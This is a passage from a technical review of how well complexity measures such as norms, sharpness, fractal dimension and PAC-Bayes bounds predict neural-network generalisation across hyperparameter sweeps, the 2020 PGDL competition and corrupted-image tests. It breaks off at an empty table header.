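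Their preferred alternative is a PAC-Bayes bound on functions rather than weights. Let $P$ be the probability that a network with random weights already labels every training example correctly. For a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, the bound limits the error ε on new data by

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1},$$

where δ and γ are small allowed probabilities of failure, one for the draw of the training set and one for the draw of the network. If random networks produced every labelling of $n$ two-class images equally often, $P$ would be $2^{-n}$ and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. If they favour labellings like the true one, $P$ is much larger and the bound is lower. Nobody can count such networks directly, so Zhang and Louis estimate $P$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes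 infinitely wide networks.

They compared the measures on MNIST after shuffling the pixels. Using the same shuffle for every image makes the task harder for a convolutional network, which relies on neighbouring pixels, while independent random shuffles destroy the signal. These are the results for ResNet-50 trained with SGD, with the saved network chosen by cross-entropy:

| Pixels | Test error | Function-space bound | PAC-Bayes measure on weights | Path norm |
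|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 10.1% | 15.4 | 2,980 |
| Same shuffle throughout | 6.0% | 17.0% | 13.5 | 3,375 |
| Independent shuffles | 46.0% | 50.4% | 13.8 | 116 |

The function-space bound rises with the error each time. The PAC-Bayes measure on weights is lower for the nearly useless network than for the one with 2.2% error, and the path norm is 26 times lower.

However, the bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it is the same for SGD and Adam and cannot explain a difference in their test errors. In the grid of 2,187 networks, only depth would change it, since the calculation treats every network as infinitely wide. The bound would stay the same when any of the other six hyperparameters changed, so its Ψ could not exceed one seventh. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, the way finite networks adapt their internal representations during training.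 Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a calibration tool. It helps to explain why CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, but hyperparameter sweeps are used to study why networks trained on the same data generalise differently.

### Sharpness follows the learning rate

Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling, but it can still track a hyperparameter instead of generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, data augmentation, mixup and the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation. They kept the networks with a training error of at most 1%. Networks trained with a higher learning rate tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, especially when they shared the same augmentation and mixup settings.

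For the residual networks, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated within each combination of augmentation and mixup. When the researchers pooled the combinations, the correlation (tau) was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the outputs. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within a combination, and many had the same test error even though their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

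A high learning rate often helps when a network trains from scratch, so a measure that falls as the learning rate rises will appear to predict generalisation. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further on a new task, can reverse this. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen hyperparameters. Higher learning rates again went with lower sharpness, but the networks with lower sharpness had higher error on altered test sets such as sketches. This was probably because large steps damaged what CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset.

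Comparing models trained at a single learning rate removes this confounder. The researchers fine-tuned 50 copies of BERT, a language model, changing only the random seed. The copies' error ranged from 45% to 95% on one test of whether they relied on superficial word overlap, but the rank correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test. This is good evidence that sharpness did not explain those differences. It is weaker evidence about ordinary test error, which was nearly the same for all the copies.

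Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a weaker claim about sharpness, that the flattest networks generalise well but sharp ones may too. Networks with equal error and very different sharpness would not refute this claim. However, the flattest networks did not consistently generalise best.

They also point out that batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay affect the noise in SGD much as the learning rate does. This matters for Ψ because a measure that tracks only SGD noise can score well on several hyperparameters and so seem to have passed several independent tests.

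### The dispute over fractal dimension

Dimensions computed from the path of the weights raise the same problem. In *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) proposed a version that measures distance by the change in loss on the training examples, and trained networks on a six-by-six grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The Ψ of this version was 0.62–0.68 on Californian house prices, 0.81–0.90 on MNIST and 0.84 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, higher each time than that of the version that uses ordinary distance between weights.

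Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments and obtained similar results on house prices and MNIST, but not with AlexNet. There, the loss-based version had a Ψ of −0.07, because several networks with high learning rates and small gaps had very high dimensions. Tan and colleagues could not find out why their results differed from the original ones.

The conditional tests, which fixed both hyperparameters, found no significant link in most cases on MNIST. The original correlation plausibly arose because the dimension is computed from 5,000 successive positions of the weights, and the learning rate affects how spread out those positions are. The dimension also failed when the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 varied. The gap changed steadily in one direction over the widths where test accuracy rose, fell and rose again. The ordinary version of the dimension followed accuracy instead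 of the gap, and the loss-based version followed neither.

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) replied in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* that Tan and colleagues had drawn their conclusions from limited experiments. Dupuis and Simsekli, who had proposed the loss-based dimension, both worked on the reply. It covers vision transformers and graph networks, which process data arranged as connected points. But much of its case rests on new measures, including the total length of the shortest tree that connects all the recorded positions of the weights. With loss-based distance, the granulated scores are:

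| Network and dataset | Dimension, along learning rate | Dimension, along batch size | Tree length, along learning rate | Tree length, along batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

These results support the critics on the fractal dimension itself. When batch size varies, it ranks networks in reverse order for both vision transformers, and it does poorly on both graph networks. The tree length, a different measure that Tan and colleagues did not test, does much better.

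The high scores for tree length still come from a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, the same design that made the dimension look good on MNIST. Larger steps can make the tree longer whether or not they affect the generalisation gap. Running the conditional tests of Tan and colleagues on tree length would help show whether it is related to the gap itself or only to the step size.

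## Checking whether a result carries over to other networks and data

A measure can do well in every test on one sweep and fail on the next, because choosing a measure is a form of fitting. The researcher tries many formulas on the same networks and keeps the one that scores best. *Machine Learning Competitions*, by Guyon, Pavao and Liu, describes picking a benchmark winner as a learning problem, which can overfit like any other.

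Some of this overfitting is due to chance, and a large sweep greatly reduces that part. If a researcher tried 40 measures that assign values at random, the best of them would typically reach a Ψ of about 0.56 on the nine-network grid used earlier, but only about 0.02 on the grid of 2,187 networks.

Even a large sweep cannot show whether a result depends on features that all its networks share. For example, the path norm predicted the effect of depth well in the grid of Jiang and colleagues but not on the CIFAR-10 networks of Dziugaite and colleagues. Many measures also have adjustable parts, such as which layer to examine or how much noise to add, and a researcher who tunes these on one sweep may be fitting patterns specific to that sweep. Training more networks from the same grid would not reveal this, because they would share the same patterns.

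The remedy, as for a model, is to fix the formula, including its sign and constants, and then score it on networks that were not used to choose it.

### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues built such a test for their competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. The competition opened on 14 July 2020, and its final phase ran from 22 October to 1 November, according to its entry page on CodaLab (*Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020).

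Entrants in this contest submitted code, whereas most machine learning contests ask for predictions on downloaded test examples. Each entry was a function that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers ran the code on their own server, without internet access, on networks they had trained for the contest. They removed the dropout layers and any record of the optimiser from the network files so that the code could not read those settings, though it could still work out depth and width.

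The competition had eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. Each task is a separate sweep on one dataset.

| Task | Phase | Networks | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 |
| 2 | Public | Network-in-Network | SVHN |
| 4 | Leaderboard | Fully convolutional, with batch normalisation | CINIC-10, ten classes |
| 5 | Leaderboard | Fully convolutional, without batch normalisation | CINIC-10, ten classes |
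| 6 | Hidden | Network-in-Network | Oxford Flowers, 102 classes |
| 7 | Hidden | Network-in-Network with extra dense layers | Oxford Pets, 37 classes |
| 8 | Hidden | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST |
| 9 | Hidden | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, with data augmentation |

VGG-like networks alternate pairs of convolutions with pooling, which shrinks the image, and end in fully connected layers. The fully convolutional networks keep the image at full size. The organisers trained all the networks to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed loss.

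Entrants could download the 150 networks in the public tasks along with their test errors. They saw only their scores on the leaderboard tasks and could submit at most five times a day. In the final phase they learned only whether their code had finished in time. The organisers hid the final tasks because entrants who see a score after every attempt can tune a measure to the leaderboard without seeing its networks.

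The score was conditional mutual information, the test for common causes described earlier, averaged over the tasks in a phase. The teams multiplied it by 100, so the maximum was 100.

The hidden phase mostly tested transfer to new datasets, because every hidden task used a VGG-like or Network-in-Network design and the public tasks included both. Only the leaderboard tasks introduced a new kind of network.

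### How the winning measures scored

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. It multiplies two numbers, both of which the code computes from training images. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well a layer's outputs separate the classes:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

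Here $K$ is the number of classes, $S_i$ is the spread of class $i$ around its centre, and $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. The value is low when classes are tight and well separated. Averaging over the other classes usually worked better than taking the maximum. The other number is the network's error on blends of two training images from the same class. Natekar and Sharma avoided blends across classes because a network that never trained on them will often mislabel them, even if it generalises well.

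Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021) took second place with the measure described in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*. It alters the training images with flips, crops, colour changes and an edge-detecting filter, and adds a penalty when the network's prediction changes. They set the size of each penalty by trial and error.

Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020) came third out of 24 with *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*. They fed blended images to each network, linked each image to its nearest neighbour in the second-to-last layer, and measured how many links joined different classes.

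Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) came fifth with a measure of how much random noise in one layer's output disturbs the next layer, described in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*.

| Measure | Public tasks | Leaderboard tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place: class separation times error on blends | 16.0 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
| Same team: margins on blended images | 24.2 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
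| Same team: margins on altered images | 25.2 | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Second place: robustness to altered images | 41.8 | not reported | 10.6 |
| Third place: links between classes | 6.3 | not run | 10.0 |
| Fifth place: noise between layers | 2.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Lassance and colleagues give 10.16 rather than 10.6 for second place, a difference too small to change the order.

Natekar and Sharma report baselines for the public tasks only. Sharpness scored 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on SVHN, the product of spectral norms divided by the margin scored 1.5 and 5.1, and VC dimension scored zero on both. The winning measure scored 32.1 on SVHN, clearly beating the baselines, but it scored 0 on CIFAR-10, no better than VC dimension. The baseline scores also depend on the implementation. In the forum thread *explain the baseline behavior*, a participant who ran the organisers' own sharpness code reported scores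 of 0.5 and 10.4.

### Scores that fell and scores that rose

The clearest case of overfitting is an early measure from Lassance and colleagues, which took the worst value of the link score over a network's last three layers, using ordinary training images. It scored 32.6 on the public tasks but 0.37 on the leaderboard tasks. Natekar and Sharma's margin measures did better on the leaderboard tasks than on the public ones, so the leaderboard tasks were not simply harder. In response, Lassance and colleagues simplified their measure and added blended images. With many graphs per network, the new version scored 11.2 on the public tasks and 13.0 on the leaderboard. For the final entry, they cut the number of graphs from 80 to one to stay within the time limit.

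Aithal and colleagues' score fell by a factor of four. Their measure has a separate penalty for each of seven kinds of alteration, and tuning these penalties on 150 networks could explain much of the fall. Some of it may also come from the tasks, because the networks in hidden tasks 6, 7 and 9 were trained on altered images. A network that has already seen flips and colour changes may pass a test based on them whether or not it generalises well.

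The measures ranked differently on the hidden tasks than on the earlier ones. If the hidden tasks had only been harder, every score would have dropped and the order would have stayed roughly the same. Of Natekar and Sharma's three final measures, the winning one had the lowest average score on both the public and the leaderboard tasks, but the highest on the hidden ones. Of the five measures that Morwani and colleagues entered in the final phase, the noise measure did best, though it had come last on the leaderboard.

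The winners computed their class-separation index on the first layer for networks of unknown design, because they judged that layer easier to compare across architectures. This choice may have helped them, although it lowered their public score. The index alone scored 25.2 on CIFAR-10 and 22.2 on SVHN when they computed it on the third layer from the end, but only 1.8 and 8.0 on the first layer.

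Four hidden tasks are too few to settle which measure is best. Natekar and Sharma's winning measure scored nine points higher on average than their measure based on margins on blended images, but 90% of that lead came from the Oxford Flowers task. On the other three tasks, the winning measure averaged 15.9 and the other 14.7. The teams also entered several versions of their measures in the final phase and reported the best, which makes the top scores slightly optimistic.

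### Reusing a held-out collection

The organisers later released all 550 networks. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) used them to test a new measure based on the distance from a training image to the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes.

The shortest route to the boundary often runs through changes that never occur in real images, such as altering border pixels that are always black. Mouton and colleagues therefore searched only in the few directions in which the training images vary most. With $f_i$ and $f_j$ the network's scores for the correct class and a rival class, and $P$ a matrix whose rows are those directions, the distance is approximately

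$$d(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\left\lVert \left(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\right) P^{\top} \right\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the denominator is how quickly that lead can shrink along the allowed directions. A standard rule gave three to eight directions per dataset, out of the thousands possible for a small colour image. Mouton and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly in small steps to improve on it.

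The measure was developed on tasks 1 to 5 only. Its average tau with test accuracy over all eight tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.24 for the unrestricted distance, whose tau was slightly negative on tasks 6 and 8. The measure averaged 27.0 on the hidden tasks under the competition's score, above the winner's 22.9.

That lead depends on task 9, where the new measure scored 51.5 and the winning entry 25.9. The winning entry was ahead on the other three hidden tasks, by 21.9 to 18.9. Task 9 is also the most like the public tasks, since it combines the dataset of task 1 with the network design of task 2. The new measure averaged only 13.3 on the leaderboard tasks, which use a different architecture.

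Mouton and colleagues also found that, in several tasks, the measure compared networks of different depths poorly. Distance was clearly related to accuracy among shallow networks and among deep ones, but the relation differed between the two groups.

After enough papers have used a released collection, its hidden tasks become part of the data on which the field chooses its measures, and a fair test needs new networks. Mouton and colleagues took care not to tune on tasks 6 to 9, but they could read in earlier papers which kinds of measure had done well there. Researchers are also more likely to publish a measure that beats the record.

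### Testing on corrupted images

A held-out collection can also use the same networks with different test images. Nakai and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, for 100 epochs each. They varied optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and seed, as well as depth and width for Network-in-Network. They then tested each network on the original CIFAR-10 test images, copies with common corruptions, and sequences of copies with small perturbations, all from the same ten classes.

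Every measure was computed from the original training images. For the altered images, the generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered test images. The analysis has three stages, and a measure that passes one can still fail the next.

**Ranking on average.** Many sharpness measures had positive Ψ scores against the gap on clean, corrupted and perturbed images. Calibration measures often predicted the gap poorly on clean images but better on altered ones. Most of that improvement came from one architecture. On corrupted images, the average Ψ of the calibration measures was 0.355 for Network-in-Network, but only 0.044 for the small convolutional network and 0.092 for the residual network. A study of Network-in-Network alone, the design used in both of the earlier large grids, would have made the calibration measures look far more useful.

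The sign-error was used to find out which hyperparameter changes a measure predicts correctly. The results differed sharply between hyperparameters.

**Choosing a network.** For each pool of candidate networks, they let a measure choose one. If $y$ is the gap on altered images, the normalised regret of the choice is

$$\frac{y_{\text{chosen}} - y_{\text{best}}}{y_{\text{worst}} - y_{\text{best}}}.$$

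Suppose the gaps in a pool range from 20 to 40 points and the measure picks a network with a gap of 23. The regret is then 3/20, or 0.15.

| Way of choosing | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input pixels | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
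| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

The best measures clearly beat random choice, but their lead over validation accuracy is much less certain because the intervals overlap widely. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 26 candidate pools were independent, when pools for corrupted and perturbed images can contain the same networks. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory, and part of it changes with the threshold for keeping runs.

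Choosing by validation accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training images, as Nakai and colleagues did, works nearly as well as choosing by the best sharpness measure and doesn't require computing sharpness. Sharpness would be more useful where labelled images are too scarce to set any aside.

### Why learning rate is harder than weight decay

For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many measures had average sign-errors close to 0.5 (chance level) or worse when only the learning rate changed. When only the weight decay changed, a much wider range of measures had low sign-errors, including calibration, information criteria (scores that trade fit against complexity) and several kinds of sharpness. Results on the perturbed images were similar. Nakai and colleagues do not explain the difference.

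A likely cause is that stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, which tends to make a network less confident, and usually also reduces the gap. Any measure that responds to weight size or confidence will then rank the networks correctly. Weight decay would therefore be an easy test, and passing it would be weak evidence that a measure explains generalisation.

The learning rate has a less consistent relation to performance on altered images. A high rate often helps networks trained from scratch, but among the fine-tuned copies of CLIP described earlier, it went with higher error on altered test sets. A measure that simply falls as the learning rate rises will therefore be right in only one of these cases. When every network trains for 100 epochs, the learning rate also affects how closely each one fits its training images.

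In Jiang and colleagues' earlier grid, higher learning rates reduced the clean gap about as consistently as stronger weight decay did, which complicates this explanation. If the same holds for the clean gap in the newer networks, the difficulty must come from how the measures respond to the learning rate or from the altered images. Plotting the gap and each measure against the learning rate, with everything else fixed, would help show which.

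### Why a low gap does not mean high accuracy

A network that fits its training data poorly can have a small gap, as an earlier example showed, and the same can happen on corrupted images:

| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Training minus corrupted | Clean minus corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 94% | 74% | 26 points | 20 points |
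| B | 88% | 80% | 65% | 23 points | 15 points |

In this hypothetical case, B has the smaller gap by either definition, but anyone who has to classify corrupted images should use A.

If all the networks fit their training data equally well, the problem disappears for the gap measured from training accuracy. Mouton and colleagues point out that in the competition, ranking networks by gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The main analysis of Nakai and colleagues comes close to this, since it keeps only networks with a training cross-entropy of 0.01 or less. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss. If the average loss is at most 0.01, then at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of the training images can be mislabelled. Gap and accuracy can then rank two networks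 differently only if their accuracies on the altered images are within 1.4 points of each other, provided the training loss and training accuracy are measured on the same images.

Nakai and colleagues also report the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images. This drop is hard to compare even between networks that fit the training data equally well, because two networks with perfect training accuracy can differ greatly on clean images, and the worse one has less accuracy to lose. Most measures tracked this drop less well than they tracked the gap from training accuracy.

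### How far the evidence reaches for transformers

The competition and the study by Nakai and colleagues cover convolutional networks on small images. Nakai and colleagues state that their ranking is not evidence about transformers. The transformer results described so far come from smaller collections, of at most 200 networks each. Some measures that worked on convolutional networks, such as adaptive sharpness, did badly on these transformers.

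Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, show how to test a result step by step on networks less and less like the original ones. They trained small transformers, most with one layer and about 220,000 parameters, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. Such networks often show grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier. Truong and colleagues wanted to predict the length of the delay in training steps, and they used the formula

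$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of squared weights when the network first fits its training data, and $V_\star$ is the value at which it generalises. The constant κ corrects for the optimiser, AdamW, which shrinks the weights more slowly than plain SGD would. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, if the starting and final sizes of the weights stay the same.

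They set κ and $V_\star$ using one combination of settings and then kept them fixed. The tests widened in three steps:

| Runs included | Number of runs | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also a different architecture, a multilayer perceptron | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also other values of $p$ | 46 | 23.3% |

Runs that differ only in their seed vary by about 20%, so an error of 17.7% is about as low as the noise allows. But each row includes the runs above it, so the later averages understate the formula's error on the new runs. The figures imply an error of about 19% for the eight perceptron runs and about 38% for the 12 runs with other values of $p$. For $p = 53$, Truong and colleagues report an error of 67%. A paper that uses nested tests should give the error for each newly added group.

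The test on a new architecture was also easier than it looks, because the perceptron's κ of 0.21 is close to the one-layer transformer's 0.24. Two versions of a two-layer transformer have values of 0.37 and about 0.18. If nothing else changed, using the one-layer transformer's κ would predict a delay about one and a half times the actual one for the first version and about 30% too short for the second. Adding a layer to the same kind of network can therefore change κ more than switching to a different kind.

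A sweep of large language models would need a target other than the generalisation gap, such as the loss on new text. A model that reads most of its training text only once has little chance to fit that text better than new text, so its gap is close to zero, and ranking such models by gap would mostly rank noise. With the new target, training loss would no longer be a nuisance variable to hold fixed, because it is already a good estimate of the loss on new text. Any other measure would have to predict something that training loss does not.

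## What sweeps have found about size, norms, sharpness and optimisation

Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures on their grid, and later studies have mostly built on or disputed their ranking. The table gives tau and Ψ from their main CIFAR-10 run, the average Ψ over five runs, and Ψ for one run on SVHN. The last row is the noisy oracle, which ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points.

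| Measure | Tau | Ψ | Ψ, five-run average | Ψ, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.151 | −0.150 |
| Spectral bound, weights measured from zero | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.438 | −0.329 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.343 | −0.220 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.123 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.298 | 0.294 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.512 | 0.517 |
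| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 | −0.285 | −0.252 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.221 | 0.131 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.489 | 0.343 |

### Size

Larger networks in the grid tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, mainly because the gap shrank with depth. In theory, the gap should grow with network size. On SVHN, the deeper network had the smaller gap in every comparison.

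The VC dimension does no better. For a convolutional network with $d$ layers, trained on $m$ images that are $n$ pixels wide, Jiang and colleagues derived a bound on test error of at least

$$\text{training error} + 4000\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\log_2 6dn)^3\,N}{m}}$$

where $N$ is roughly the number of weights. A network with one weight per training image already gets a bound above 400,000%. The extra factors for depth and image size don't improve the ranking either, since the VC measure has the same score as the plain parameter count along every hyperparameter.

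### Norms

Norm-based theories replace the number of weights with their size. If each layer can stretch its input only a little, the network's output can't change abruptly, and the network should generalise well however many weights it has. The main part of the spectral bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\,\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_j\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2}$$

where $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, $\|W_i\|_F$ is its Frobenius norm, and γ is the margin that 90% of the training images exceed. Jiang and colleagues scored the parts separately to find out why the whole bound ranks networks backwards.

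| Part of the bound | Score along depth | Average score along the other six | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 | −0.411 | −0.482 |
| The same product, rebalanced for depth | 0.909 | −0.411 | −0.223 |
| Sum of Frobenius-to-spectral ratios | −0.898 | 0.433 | 0.243 |

A product over layers tends to grow as layers are added, while the gap usually shrinks. Rebalancing, which takes the $d$-th root of the product and multiplies it by $d$, reverses the sign of the score along depth. But the spectral norms also rise as the gap falls along every other hyperparameter, and rebalancing can't change that. Along the learning rate, the product of spectral norms scores −0.722, while the product of Frobenius norms scores 0.538. Higher learning rates therefore tended to increase the maximum amount a layer can stretch an input while reducing the total size of its weights.

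The results for distance from the starting weights also contradict theory, which predicts that solutions closer to the starting point generalise better. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was the cause, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. However, the correlation between distance and the generalisation gap was still negative among networks trained without weight decay.

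These norms predict the generalisation gap worst when dropout varies. More dropout almost always narrowed the gap but tended to raise the norms, so the distance from the starting weights scores −0.833, the spectral bound −0.762 and the parameter norm −0.516. A plausible reason is that networks with more dropout needed more steps to reach a low loss, so their weights had longer to grow.

The path norm did best among the well-known norms. It is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is all ones. It was positively correlated with the generalisation gap along all seven hyperparameters, but most of its strength came from depth, where it scored 0.934. Its average over the other six was 0.207, against 0.449 for the noisy oracle. The Fisher–Rao metric, a lower bound on the path norm, was negatively correlated with the gap along depth, with a score of −0.553.

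The study's full results list a path norm with a Ψ of 0.280 and a score of −0.190 along dropout, while its main results give 0.311 and 0.270. This appears to be a labelling error, because in the five-run averages the version with a negative dropout score is the path norm divided by the margin.

Dividing by the margin generally made little difference. It changed the five-run Ψ of the path norm from 0.298 to 0.275 and that of the product of spectral norms from −0.489 to −0.467. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* found that margins measured at the input and inside the network predict generalisation in some settings but not in others.

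Later work has made the path norm look less dependable. Every measure that Dziugaite and colleagues tested, including the path norm, failed completely in at least one environment, and Zhang and Louis showed that changing the optimiser or learning rate can reverse its trend. In the sweeps of Cheng and colleagues, it was the best single measure for 30 ResNet18 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, misordering only 8.3% of pairs. Without batch normalisation, it misordered 39.1% of pairs for ResNet18 and 49.2%, about the same as guessing, for VGG13, a 13-layer convolutional network.

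### Sharpness

The case for sharpness is that a solution which survives disturbance to its weights does not depend on fine details of the training set. In the 2019 study, researchers used a binary search to find how large a disturbance a network could take before its training error reached 10%. In the random version, they added Gaussian noise to the weights several times and averaged the accuracy. In the worst-case version, they searched for the most damaging disturbance of a given size by following the gradient of the loss uphill, starting from a random nearby point because the gradient at the trained weights is almost zero.

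| Kind of disturbance | Quantity scored | Tau | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, scaled to each weight | sharpness alone | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst case, same limit for all weights | sharpness alone | 0.399 | 0.406 |
| Worst case, same limit for all weights | sharpness and parameter norm | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Random, scaled to each weight | sharpness alone | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Random, same noise for all weights | sharpness alone | 0.303 | 0.346 |
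| Random, same noise for all weights | sharpness and parameter norm | 0.293 | 0.360 |

Measures based on worst-case disturbances to the weights predicted the generalisation gap better than measures based on random ones. Including the parameter norm made almost no difference, which fits poorly with PAC-Bayes theory, whose bounds contain both the norm and the size of the disturbance.

The best measure is the sharpness term from a generalisation bound, and it predicts generalisation well only when used without the rest of the bound. The full bound, which Jiang and colleagues derived for perturbations scaled to each weight, scores −0.059 with the weights measured from zero and −0.541 with them measured from their starting values. It adds one term for every weight, so it scores the same as the parameter count along depth and width. The proof of the bound therefore does little to explain why the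 sharpness term works.

The ranking of measures also depends on how long the networks train. Jiang and colleagues first ran the CIFAR-10 analysis on networks trained to a loss of 0.01, which had fitted their training data almost completely, and a sharpness measure ranked best. When they repeated it on networks stopped at a loss of 0.1, the Ψ of the best sharpness measure fell from 0.516 to 0.256, while the path norm rose to 0.345 and became the best measure. The noisy oracle scored about the same, so the generalisation gaps had not become harder to rank.

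Newer studies have found more limits:

- *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) compares ResNet-20 networks trained with batches of 32 and 8,192. With large batches, the highest curvature of the loss was 613 rather than 94, and the gap between test and training loss was 0.399 rather than 0.229. Among 20 networks that shared a batch size and differed only in seed, there was no correlation, although a test on 20 runs can easily miss a correlation weaker than 0.6. Sharpness did not track the gap across optimisers. On wider residual networks the correlation even had the wrong sign, but the uncertainty there was too large to establish a reversal.
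- *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a language model. Its grids vary learning rate and batch size for SGD, with and without momentum, and also weight decay for AdamW. Classical sharpness was not a reliable guide to the gap, and under AdamW it had a strong negative correlation with it.
- *Rényi Sharpness* reports better rankings than older sharpness measures. Its formula has an adjustable order, α, and the researchers reported the value of α that correlated best with the gap on the networks they were scoring. Some of the advantage may be tuning, and a fair comparison would fix α first and then use new networks.

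These studies contradict the 2019 result less directly than they seem to, because curvature describes the loss surface immediately around the trained weights, while the 2019 search used much larger disturbances, continuing until the network had begun to fail. Nakai and colleagues found that a form of sharpness was also the best single measure for choosing a network when the test images were corrupted. Cheng and colleagues tested directly how much the size of the disturbance matters.

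### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the loss on new data of a randomly disturbed network is at most

$$\text{training loss under disturbance} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for $m$ training examples and an allowed failure probability δ. The first term is low when the solution is flat. KL is the divergence between the distribution of disturbed networks and one fixed before training, and it measures complexity. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same spread σ, and the fixed one is centred on zero, KL is the squared parameter norm divided by $2\sigma^2$.

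Cheng and colleagues tested the two quantities as a pair using the Pareto contradiction rate, which is the error rate among comparisons where one network is lower on both.

They combined four sharpness measures with four complexity measures, which gives sixteen pairs. Two of the sharpness measures are the total curvature and the highest curvature of the loss, with each weight's movement scaled to its size. The other two are finite-scale versions. For the total, it is

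$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[L(w+\sigma\epsilon)\right]-L(w)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \epsilon_i = |w_i|\,z_i,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and each $z_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. As σ approaches zero, this becomes half the total curvature. Cheng and colleagues report their main results at σ = 0.5, where a typical weight moves by about a third of its own value and some weights move by more than all of it. The finite-scale version of the highest curvature searches for the worst single direction and steps both ways along it, so that the slope of the loss cancels out.

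The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the path norm, the product of spectral norms and the function norm. The path norm and the spectral product include a correction for depth. The function norm is the size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of images, after subtracting each image's average score. Any two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same function norm.

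The next table gives contradiction rates for pairs that include the parameter norm, for networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Total curvature | Highest curvature | Total, σ = 0.5 | Highest, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
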